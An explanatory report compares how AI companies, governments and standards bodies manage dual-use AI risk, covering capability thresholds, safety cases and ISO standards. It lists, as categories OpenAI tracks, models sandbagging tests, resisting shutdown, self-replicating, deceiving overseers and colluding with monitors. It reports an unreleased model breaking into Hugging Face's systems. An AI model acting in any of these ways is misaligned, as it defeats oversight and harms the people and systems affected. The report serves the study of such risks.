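# How risk management frameworks for dual-use AI compare across companies, governments and standards bodies

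## What dual-use AI is and what risk management involves

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that can be used for beneficial purposes but also to cause serious harm, such as by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. Export-control officials have long used the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, likens advanced AI models to goods such as sensors, lasers and avionics, which are covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states. Harmful uses of AI need not be military, however, and much of the worry is about individuals or small groups who could not do the damage without help.

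AI developers, standards organisations, government agencies and legislatures have all written frameworks for managing that risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These are policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The report also says that most risk management efforts are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. The frameworks differ on which harms to cover, how much risk to accept and who checks the developer.

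### One capability, two users

Working with viruses takes practical knowledge that people usually learn in the lab, such as how to tell why a culture died or which step of a procedure went wrong. AI models can now supply some of that knowledge. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which o3, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, did better than 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. The same advice could help a vaccine researcher fix a failing experiment or help someone grow a pathogen as a weapon.

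In a chemical example from the same report, researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial modifications, used it to make them more toxic. Any tool that can reduce toxicity must contain a usable measure of it, and a user can apply that same measure to increase toxicity.

In computer security, attackers and defenders both need to find vulnerabilities, which are mistakes in software that let an outsider make a program do things its owner never intended. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden's directive to US agencies on AI, addresses both uses. Its definition of a dangerous model includes one that enables powerful attacks through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". It also orders the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security to run pilot projects, within 180 days, that use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in government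 systems. Attackers and defenders both start by reading the code to find a flaw. The attacker then writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, while the defender writes a patch and has to get it onto every affected machine. Defenders often write exploits too, to confirm that a flaw is real.

A developer therefore can't remove only the harmful half of a capability. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, limit who has access, or leave some data out of training, but each of these safeguards is likely to hinder some legitimate users. A user's profession isn't enough to show that a request is safe, because the scientists whom the beneficial use is supposed to serve may also misuse the model. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had shut down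 multiple potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, though this is the company's own account.

### The US definition and its neighbours

Biden's order contains a formal definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Under it, a model qualifies if:

- its developers trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (the model learns by predicting missing parts of the data, without human labels);
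- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts; and
- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The text lists three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model still meets the definition if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. The definition is based on underlying ability because safeguards can fail and people can remove them.

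The order also had to specify when companies must report, and a model's abilities are hard to establish before it exists. Companies that developed such models, or showed an intent to, had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests (structured attempts to find a model's flaws). Until the Secretary of Commerce set better technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

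The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security applied the definition to a real model in a 2024 comment on draft federal guidance, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It went point by point through ESM3, a family of models that design proteins, and concluded that ESM3 meets every criterion. The developers trained ESM3 on 2.78 billion proteins by having it fill in masked portions of the data. The largest version has 98 billion parameters, and the developers advertise uses from medicine to clean energy. They also removed viral sequences from the training data for one version, which the Center reads as a sign that they had considered the risk of misuse.

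Only the largest version meets the size criterion of "tens of billions" of parameters. The other two have 7 billion and 1.8 billion, and the version with publicly available weights (the parameters themselves, which anyone can download and alter) derives from the smallest. The criterion therefore excludes the version that the developers control least, so parameter count is at best a rough indicator of danger.

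The definition stopped being US policy on 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The phrase remains in use, notably in guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

"Frontier AI" is now the more common term. It means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model stops counting as frontier AI when more capable ones appear, even though it keeps all its abilities.

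Trump's own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons, and outsiders can't apply it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the administration had yet to release its framework and that nobody outside could tell which models it covers.

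The European Union's AI Act has a third term, the general-purpose model "with systemic risk", for the large-scale risk that arises from the most capable models. (The phrase can mislead. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, and put weapons and cyberattacks under malicious use.)

The newest models from the largest developers very likely fit all of these descriptions, but other models fit only some. The largest ESM3 model is dual-use under the Center's interpretation, but few people would call it frontier AI because it can't hold a conversation or write software. A general-purpose model that was strong in biology and mediocre at hacking could have met Biden's definition but would presumably fall outside Trump's.

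### Risk and the four steps of managing it

The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the AI Act's definitions, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is to occur and how severe it would be. This definition works for all the frameworks, which need something more precise than the everyday sense of risk as anything that might go wrong.

The word "combination" leaves room for judgement. The simplest method is to multiply probability by severity. A one-in-ten chance of losing €1,000 and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1 million both come to an average loss of €100. Most households would still treat them very differently, because they could absorb the smaller loss but the larger one would ruin them. The harms at issue in dual-use AI resemble the €1 million loss, except that nobody knows their probability with any confidence.

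Measuring a model's capability is only one part of estimating its risk. The 94% figure for virology troubleshooting describes what a model can do. A risk estimate also has to cover how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would complete all the other steps of making a weapon, and how much harm would follow.

Risk management is the process for handling such estimates. Its four core steps are identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment.

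*Identification* means listing what could go wrong and how. In a bakery, for example, staff might cut a lemon cake with the knife they used for the walnut cake, then serve it to a customer with a nut allergy.

*Analysis* means working out how likely that is and how bad it would be. Suppose the café serves 1,000 people a week, ten of them have a nut allergy, and the staff share the knife on most days. Most reactions would be mild, but one could be fatal.

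*Evaluation* compares this result with the owner's risk criteria, which she uses to judge whether a risk is acceptable. She may accept that a few customers burn their tongues on hot coffee every week, but refuse any risk of a death that a cheap precaution would prevent. The risk from the shared knife is unacceptable by these criteria. It helps if she sets them beforehand, since otherwise she may let walnut cake sales influence them.

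*Treatment* is what she does about the risk. She could drop the walnut cake, buy a second knife and label everything, or take out insurance, which protects her but not the customer. If she buys the knife, some risk remains, because a hurried assistant will one day pick up the wrong one. She has to analyse and evaluate this *residual risk* too before she accepts it.

A developer of dual-use AI goes through the same steps with worse information, and two of the terms are easy to confuse. A "model evaluation" tests what a model can do or tends to do, so it belongs mostly to risk analysis. "Risk evaluation" means comparing the risk with the criteria, and a company can run hundreds of model evaluations without having decided how much risk it will accept.

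Information is worst at the analysis stage. Bengio and colleagues write that the main evidence gap for biological and chemical risks is in getting from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, would provide the most direct evidence. Such studies are rare and expensive, and a realistic one on weapons might break national security law or an international treaty. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

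For ESM3, the steps between identifying a risk and treating it are missing, at least in public. The developers removed viral and toxin sequences from the open version, along with 9,462 related keywords, about 14% of the total. This filtering is a form of risk treatment, which implies that they had identified a risk. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security knew of no public study of how much such models add to the danger of misuse, and it pointed out that others could restore the viral data by training the model further. Without that analysis, outsiders can't tell whether the filtering was too weak or stricter than the risk required.

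### Four kinds of instrument

The documents that tell developers to do all this differ greatly in force. Four kinds matter here.

A company policy is a developer's promise about its own conduct, which the developer can rewrite. A consensus standard is agreed by experts from many organisations through a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firms adopt it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it. Government guidance is official but not compulsory. For example, NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the agency's draft AI 800-1 as "voluntary best practices". A law binds everyone within its scope. The rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. In the United States, the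 binding rules come from the states. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the field, lists California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and an Illinois requirement for annual independent audits from 2028.

| Kind | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach | Main instruments |
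|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The developer | The developer, by its own promise | Criticism and loss of trust; no legal penalty from the policy itself | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework; Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework |
| Consensus standard | Expert committees of a standards body | Organisations that adopt it or accept it in a contract | Loss of a certificate, where one exists; a claim for breach of contract | ISO 31000; ISO/IEC 23894; ISO/IEC 42001 |
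| Voluntary government guidance | A government agency | Nobody | No formal penalty | NIST AI 800-1 (draft); the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 |
| Law | A legislature | Every developer within its scope | Fines or other legal penalties | EU AI Act; the California, New York and Illinois laws |

Company frameworks and government requirements overlap. For example, California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which began as voluntary commitments.

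The federal testing framework is harder to classify, though it is voluntary on paper. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and Trump's order rules out reading this as a licensing requirement. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, doubts that companies feel free to decline. She notes that in the eight weeks after Trump's order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 through a two-week restricted rollout. She guesses that the companies comply because resisting would be worse for them. Their motives are uncertain, but the shutdown shows that the government has compulsory powers available when it asks for voluntary cooperation.

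Two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill in November 2026 that would explicitly require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would also extend the review from cyber capabilities to chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so the review would cover most of what Biden's definition had covered.

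## How companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds

A frontier safety framework lets a developer manage a risk that it can't yet estimate. Nobody can compute the probability that someone will use a particular model to start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, but a developer can test whether the model has the abilities such an attack would need, and decide in advance what to do if it does.

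Companies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds decide in advance which safeguards a model will need if tests show that it has reached a given level of capability. Higher thresholds call for stronger safeguards. This lets a company plan without having to predict when its models will reach each threshold. The company can also settle objections from people who would rather avoid the restrictions before a model reaches the threshold.

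A *capability threshold* describes a level of model ability that, once reached, requires a developer to strengthen its safeguards. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and that the first company piloted one that September. METR has since counted twelve. Developers typically test their models for dangerous abilities during training, before deployment and after it.

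Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company policy to tie safeguards to capability thresholds. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which credited other organisations for publishing such policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do the same. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

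In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader case for this approach (Amodei, 2026). He argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on what developers do, rather than being fixed. Whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon, for example, depends in his view on which safeguards its developer put in place and how the developer tested them.

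Capability thresholds rest on the claim that a model needs the strongest safeguards only once it reaches a certain level of ability. The claim matters commercially because safeguards cost money and get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that, in the areas it tracked, its models' own limitations had so far made them safe to deploy even without safeguards, but it expected that to change soon.

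### What OpenAI tracks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as starting at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Other policies cover smaller harms. OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to monitor most closely. Three areas, which it calls Tracked Categories, currently meet them: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

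Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, *High* for models that significantly increase an existing danger and *Critical* for models that create a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model would let more people attempt attacks that experts already know how to carry out, while a Critical model might help an expert create something that nobody has had to defend against before. The first version of the framework also had "low" and "medium" levels, but OpenAI removed them because they did not affect its decisions.

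| Tracked Category | High: what the model can do | What OpenAI requires at High | Critical: what the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | High-standard security controls; safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, complete the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
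| Cybersecurity | Automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | High-standard security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a high-level goal alone |
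| AI self-improvement | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | High-standard security controls | Work as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The biological threshold concerns help given to a "novice", which means anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A chemistry graduate counts, but someone who failed school biology probably doesn't. The help also has to be *counterfactual*, meaning that the person couldn't have got it otherwise. A model hasn't crossed the threshold if a search engine and textbooks would have served equally well in 2021.

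OpenAI must have safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model acts against its developers' intentions, before it uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company. High biological capability doesn't trigger this requirement. The difference is that a model that is good at hacking could get around the controls OpenAI relies on to manage every other risk.

OpenAI requires only security controls for models with High self-improvement capability. It treats this level mainly as a warning that it should already have made significant progress on the much larger investments needed at the Critical level.

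Critical self-improvement is the only one of these thresholds that specifies a speed. OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. That is a fifth of the 2024 time, which implies that the original step took about 20 weeks. The faster pace must also last for several months. If that means three months, OpenAI would have produced roughly three new generations before this test could confirm that the threshold had been crossed. The company calls this a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research scientist, which could give an earlier warning but is harder to define.

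In all three categories, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not define that standard, so it leaves open what would allow development to resume. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, drew attention to this gap. OpenAI said in Version 2 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had any.

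OpenAI also lists five Research Categories. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm but that don't meet its criteria for tracking, in some cases because nobody can yet measure them rigorously:

- *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction;
- *sandbagging*, when a model performs differently in tests from how it performs in real use;
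- *autonomous replication and adaptation*, the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources;
- *undermining safeguards*, for example by deceiving its overseers or colluding with the models that monitor it; and
- *nuclear and radiological* capabilities, which OpenAI can't fully study outside a classified setting.

These categories have no High or Critical levels of their own, but some of them affect how OpenAI treats the Tracked Categories. Sandbagging, in which a model underperforms in tests, makes every threshold harder to apply. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or, failing that, by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If a model was found to undermine safeguards and was also High or Critical in a Tracked Category, the argument for its safeguards would have to hold even if the model worked against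 them.

### From a test result to a decision

Before OpenAI sells access to a new model, it decides whether its framework applies. The framework applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. It covers every frontier model meant for outside users, and any AI agent for internal use that substantially advances what such systems can do.

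A change in how people can use an existing model may also require a new assessment. If OpenAI published the weights of a model it had previously offered only through its own website, it would have to assess the model again, because outsiders could then retrain it to remove its refusals.

OpenAI then runs automated tests, which it calls *scalable evaluations*. Each has an indicative threshold, a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. The biological tests, for instance, cover five stages of creating a threat and include questions on troubleshooting lab work.

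OpenAI tries to test the model as a determined attacker would use it. The test version rarely refuses on safety grounds, runs at the highest settings and has the best available supporting software. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

The results go into a *Capabilities Report* for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a *deep dive*, which might involve outside experts, a study in a real laboratory or independent testers.

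To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has to compare a set of test scores with a sentence about "meaningful" help to a novice. The framework calls for holistic judgement of all the evidence. It doesn't include the indicative scores, and a score alone wouldn't settle the matter. OpenAI has committed in advance to the question and a set of consequences, but people still have to decide the answer when a release is waiting.

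A fixed score would be easy to check but also easy to get wrong. Models may do well on a biology test because similar questions appeared in their training data, or badly because the testers gave them poor tools. A group that can look at how the tests were run may catch either mistake, which is a good reason to leave the decision to such a group. However, this gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

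If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI prepares a *Safeguards Report*, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work and assesses the residual risk. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on, but it dropped this method in Version 2 and now calls it flawed. A model that refuses a plain question may still answer the same question when it is disguised, so a low score with safeguards on would be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

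The report has to address both malicious users and misaligned models. For malicious users, OpenAI can argue that they won't be able to extract the harmful capability from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse it. These arguments can substitute for one another. For example, if OpenAI offered a biology model only to vetted laboratories, it could rely more on trust and less on refusals.

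To address the risk of misalignment, a company might argue that its model lacks the ability to act alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that human and automated overseers would stop it, or that the system gives it no way to do damage.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence or proposes stronger safeguards. It judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI gives no figure for what is sufficient. The group must also consider comparable models from other companies, and OpenAI allows itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

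OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. The group therefore has a guaranteed advisory role in the ordinary process but no veto. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them. This arrangement keeps responsibility with one identifiable person, but that person also has the most reason to want the product released.

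OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning for each major deployment, along with information about safeguards when a model is beyond the High capability threshold. It may shorten or redact these disclosures. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, says the company will keep publishing these findings with each frontier model.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act. It uses "systemic risk" to cover both the catastrophic risks in the Californian law and the systemic risks in the European one, and it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed externally. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices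 that go beyond what the law requires.

### Anthropic's levels, plans and reports

Anthropic began with a set of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. A teaching lab that grows harmless bacteria works at biosafety level 1, with handwashing and ordinary benches. Researchers who study Ebola work at level 4, in sealed rooms and pressurised suits. The organism determines the level, and the lab must have the right containment in place before it receives the organism.

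Anthropic applied the rule used in biosafety to AI models, requiring stricter safeguards for more capable models. The comparison is useful but limited, because a lab knows which virus it has ordered, while an AI developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it. The model may therefore exist before anyone knows what level of containment it needs, which is one reason developers test during training as well as before release.

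Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* describes three additions. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic intends to take itself from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with its plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. It must also submit its Risk Reports, which explain how it is managing risk as its models improve, to outside reviewers who know the field and have no major conflicts of interest.

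Anthropic's new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which makes it easier to see what Anthropic has undertaken to do. A single list can mix measures that one company can take on alone with measures that would only make sense if every competitor adopted them too. Some of the more demanding measures may be among the industry recommendations, which no company has to follow.

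Under the Roadmap, a developer promises a safeguard by a certain date, whatever its models can do by then, instead of promising it for whenever a model reaches a capability threshold.

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal, since completed, for testing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It aimed to find jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders who find such weaknesses, and hundreds had taken part. Anthropic gave itself until 1 January 2027 and had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed.

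According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared it with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons safeguards between 20 April and 11 September. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October, almost three months early.

A dated goal like this has an advantage over a threshold, because the company starts work before it needs the safeguard and outsiders can see whether it meets the deadline. But if one of Anthropic's models had become much more dangerous in June 2026, the goal itself would not have required the new method to be ready by then. Anthropic also wrote the goal and was to judge in its own report whether it had met it.

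Thresholds still seem to matter in Anthropic's policy, although the most recent evidence is second-hand. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary reviewed by a human editor, repeats a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The news came a day before the company's shares were due to start trading.

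Techkoll also cites CASRAI, a research-administration organisation, on a change in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had written in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development. By 10 November, according to CASRAI, Anthropic had changed this to "has met".

If Techkoll's account is accurate, Anthropic has told investors that it has crossed one of its own safety thresholds. Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to be accurate in a document for investors. The threshold appears to concern much the same danger as OpenAI's self-improvement category. However, Techkoll doesn't identify which part of the policy Anthropic activated, and a threshold's usefulness depends on the safeguards it triggers.

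### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, as defined in its framework, in Astra, a model still in development. Several days of testing had shown a large advance in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI reached its conclusion the night before publication, based on the test results and expert opinion. Its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High.

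OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model had reached it. Under version 2, a company team that forecasts Critical capability must add safeguards during development, but the requirement to halt development applies only at the Critical threshold. By announcing its doubts, OpenAI accepted the duty to add safeguards before it knew whether it also had to halt development.

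It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. It also said it would have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model's capabilities.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra had continued or resumed under the stricter rules, but a significant amount of other work remained paused.

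OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and a July incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause can't be attributed entirely to the framework, since a serious security breach might have led to one without any threshold.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI firmly concluded from further tests that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level in any category.

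OpenAI then released it with restrictions. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, according to the company's launch announcement, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. Since attackers and defenders make much the same requests, OpenAI relied partly on who was asking. The framework allows this argument from trust in a Safeguards Report.

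The threshold worked as the companies argue it should. OpenAI had described 16 months earlier what a Critical cyber model could do, specifically enough for its staff to recognise one. It made its doubts public within a day of forming them and slowed work that it had strong commercial reasons to continue.

OpenAI's promised response matches the framework's text less closely. Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard of safeguards. In August the company announced stricter controls for Astra, but neither of its posts that month presented them as that standard. OpenAI could fairly reply that Astra wasn't yet officially Critical. That argument no longer held from 1 September, when continued development was consistent with the framework only if OpenAI had by then specified the standard that version 2 left blank.

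OpenAI had also expected to revise the framework before any model came this far, but it had not done so by 18 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document and that most of it dates back to 2023. In its own post, OpenAI said more cautiously that it would "evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach that would build on it and go beyond it.

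### From thresholds to safety cases

OpenAI has begun to describe a broader approach that relies on safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them.

The main difference between a safety case and a threshold is that limited evidence tends to delay release under a safety case but allow it under a threshold. Suppose a new model scores below every indicative threshold, but the tests were hurried. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model hasn't reached High and recommend no further action. With a safety case, someone has to argue that the model is safe enough, and hurried tests would weaken that argument.

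In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed applying the idea well before release. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI called this an aspiration and conceded that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that nobody had planned for. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

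By 18 November it was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment to employees, and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the protections as a whole are sufficient for what the model can do and what it has access to. The company said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

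These reviews close a gap in Version 2. It covered some internal systems and required safeguards during development at the Critical level, but most of its requirements took effect only when OpenAI wanted to give outsiders access. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. A review before employees start using a model would at least require someone to consider the risk of that kind of accident.

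OpenAI is less clear about who has to agree. Under version 2 of its framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every covered deployment. In November, OpenAI wrote that the group "may" review the company's determinations and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. This wording could reflect the larger number of reviews, since a small panel can't examine every step of every project, but it also allows decisions that neither body sees.

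To argue in a safety case that a model is acceptably safe, OpenAI has to say how much risk it would accept, a decision that a capability threshold lets a developer postpone. The company can use a threshold to decide when to start worrying about a model's hacking skills and a list of safeguards to decide what to do about them, but neither establishes whether the remaining risk is small enough. In risk management terms, OpenAI has written detailed instructions for analysis and treatment, but its risk criteria still depend on the word "sufficiently".

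## How standards bodies define a general risk process

A risk management standard sets out a procedure that any organisation can use to find the dangers it faces, judge how serious they are and decide what to do about them. The standard doesn't name any dangers itself, whereas company frameworks start from a few named ones.

ISO publishes most of the relevant standards, often jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO reviews each of its standards every five years, as Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*.

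Supporters of standards first point out that makers of medical devices, cars and aircraft have used this kind of process for decades, and that committees have revised the documents as experience built up. Because the process doesn't depend on any one hazard, a developer could use it to manage risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks or a danger nobody has named yet. The standards also make top management responsible for the result.

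Outsiders can audit the process too. An auditor at an infusion pump maker can ask for the list of hazards, the criteria the company set before it analysed them, and the signature of whoever accepted the remaining risk. The same auditor could ask an AI developer for these records without knowing how to train a model, and could fairly easily spot criteria written after the test results were known. Judging whether the criteria were any good would be much harder, because the auditor would need to understand the hazard.

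### Five documents and what they do

Five documents matter most for the comparison with company frameworks:

- *ISO 31000* gives guidelines for managing the risks an organisation faces. ISO's *Risk management*, the catalogue entry for the standard, describes the 2018 edition as a common approach to any type of risk in any industry.
- *ISO/IEC 23894* applies ISO 31000 to AI. For example, it tells organisations to collect and review public information about comparable systems on the market.
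- *ISO/IEC 42001* sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the way an organisation runs all its AI-related processes. Risk management is only one part of this.
- *ISO/IEC Guide 51* is for people who write standards. It tells them how to deal with safety.
- *ISO 14971* tells manufacturers of medical devices how to manage the risks of their products.

ISO 31000 contains advice, so a company can't pass or fail it. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and an outside body can certify that a company meets them. A certificate is evidence about the organisation, but it doesn't establish that any particular model is safe. A developer could release a dangerous model and keep its certificate if it followed its own procedures when deciding to release it.

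Guide 51 is more specific about treatment. It ranks three ways of reducing risk: make the design inherently safe, then add guards and protective devices, then give users information. For example, the maker of a food processor should first try to design it so that fingers can't reach the blade. If that fails, the maker can add a lid that stops the motor when someone opens it, and lastly a warning in the manual.

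This ranking is hard to apply to dual-use AI. The harmful and beneficial uses of a capability are so hard to separate that a developer has to rely heavily on guards such as refusals. Information for users, such as a warning label on a food processor, works because the user wants to avoid injury, so it doesn't help at all against someone who intends to cause harm.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO 14971 defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is nearly the same as the definition in the EU's AI Act. Which definition a company uses affects whose losses it has to count.

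Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and two years later a criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Nobody traces the attack back to the model. If the developer's objectives are revenue and a good reputation, the attack doesn't affect them, so it isn't a risk to the developer under the ISO 31000 definition. Under the ISO 14971 definition, the harm to patients still counts in full.

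ISO 31000 allows a company to close this gap by making public safety one of its objectives. But the company decides whether to do so and how much weight to give public safety against its other objectives.

The ISO 31000 definition of risk covers gains as well as losses, because outcomes can also be better than expected. ISO/IEC 23894 therefore tells organisations to decide how to define and measure both positive and negative consequences. A developer could then include faster vaccine research and easier weapons research in the same assessment. A developer that defines risk as harm has to consider benefits separately, when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. This makes it harder to overlook a small chance of disaster because of a large commercial gain.

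The ISO 31000 approach has an advantage where knowledge is poor. It calls for organisations to consider the limits of what they know and the reliability of their information. A definition of risk that depends on probability is harder to use for something as uncertain as an AI-assisted epidemic.

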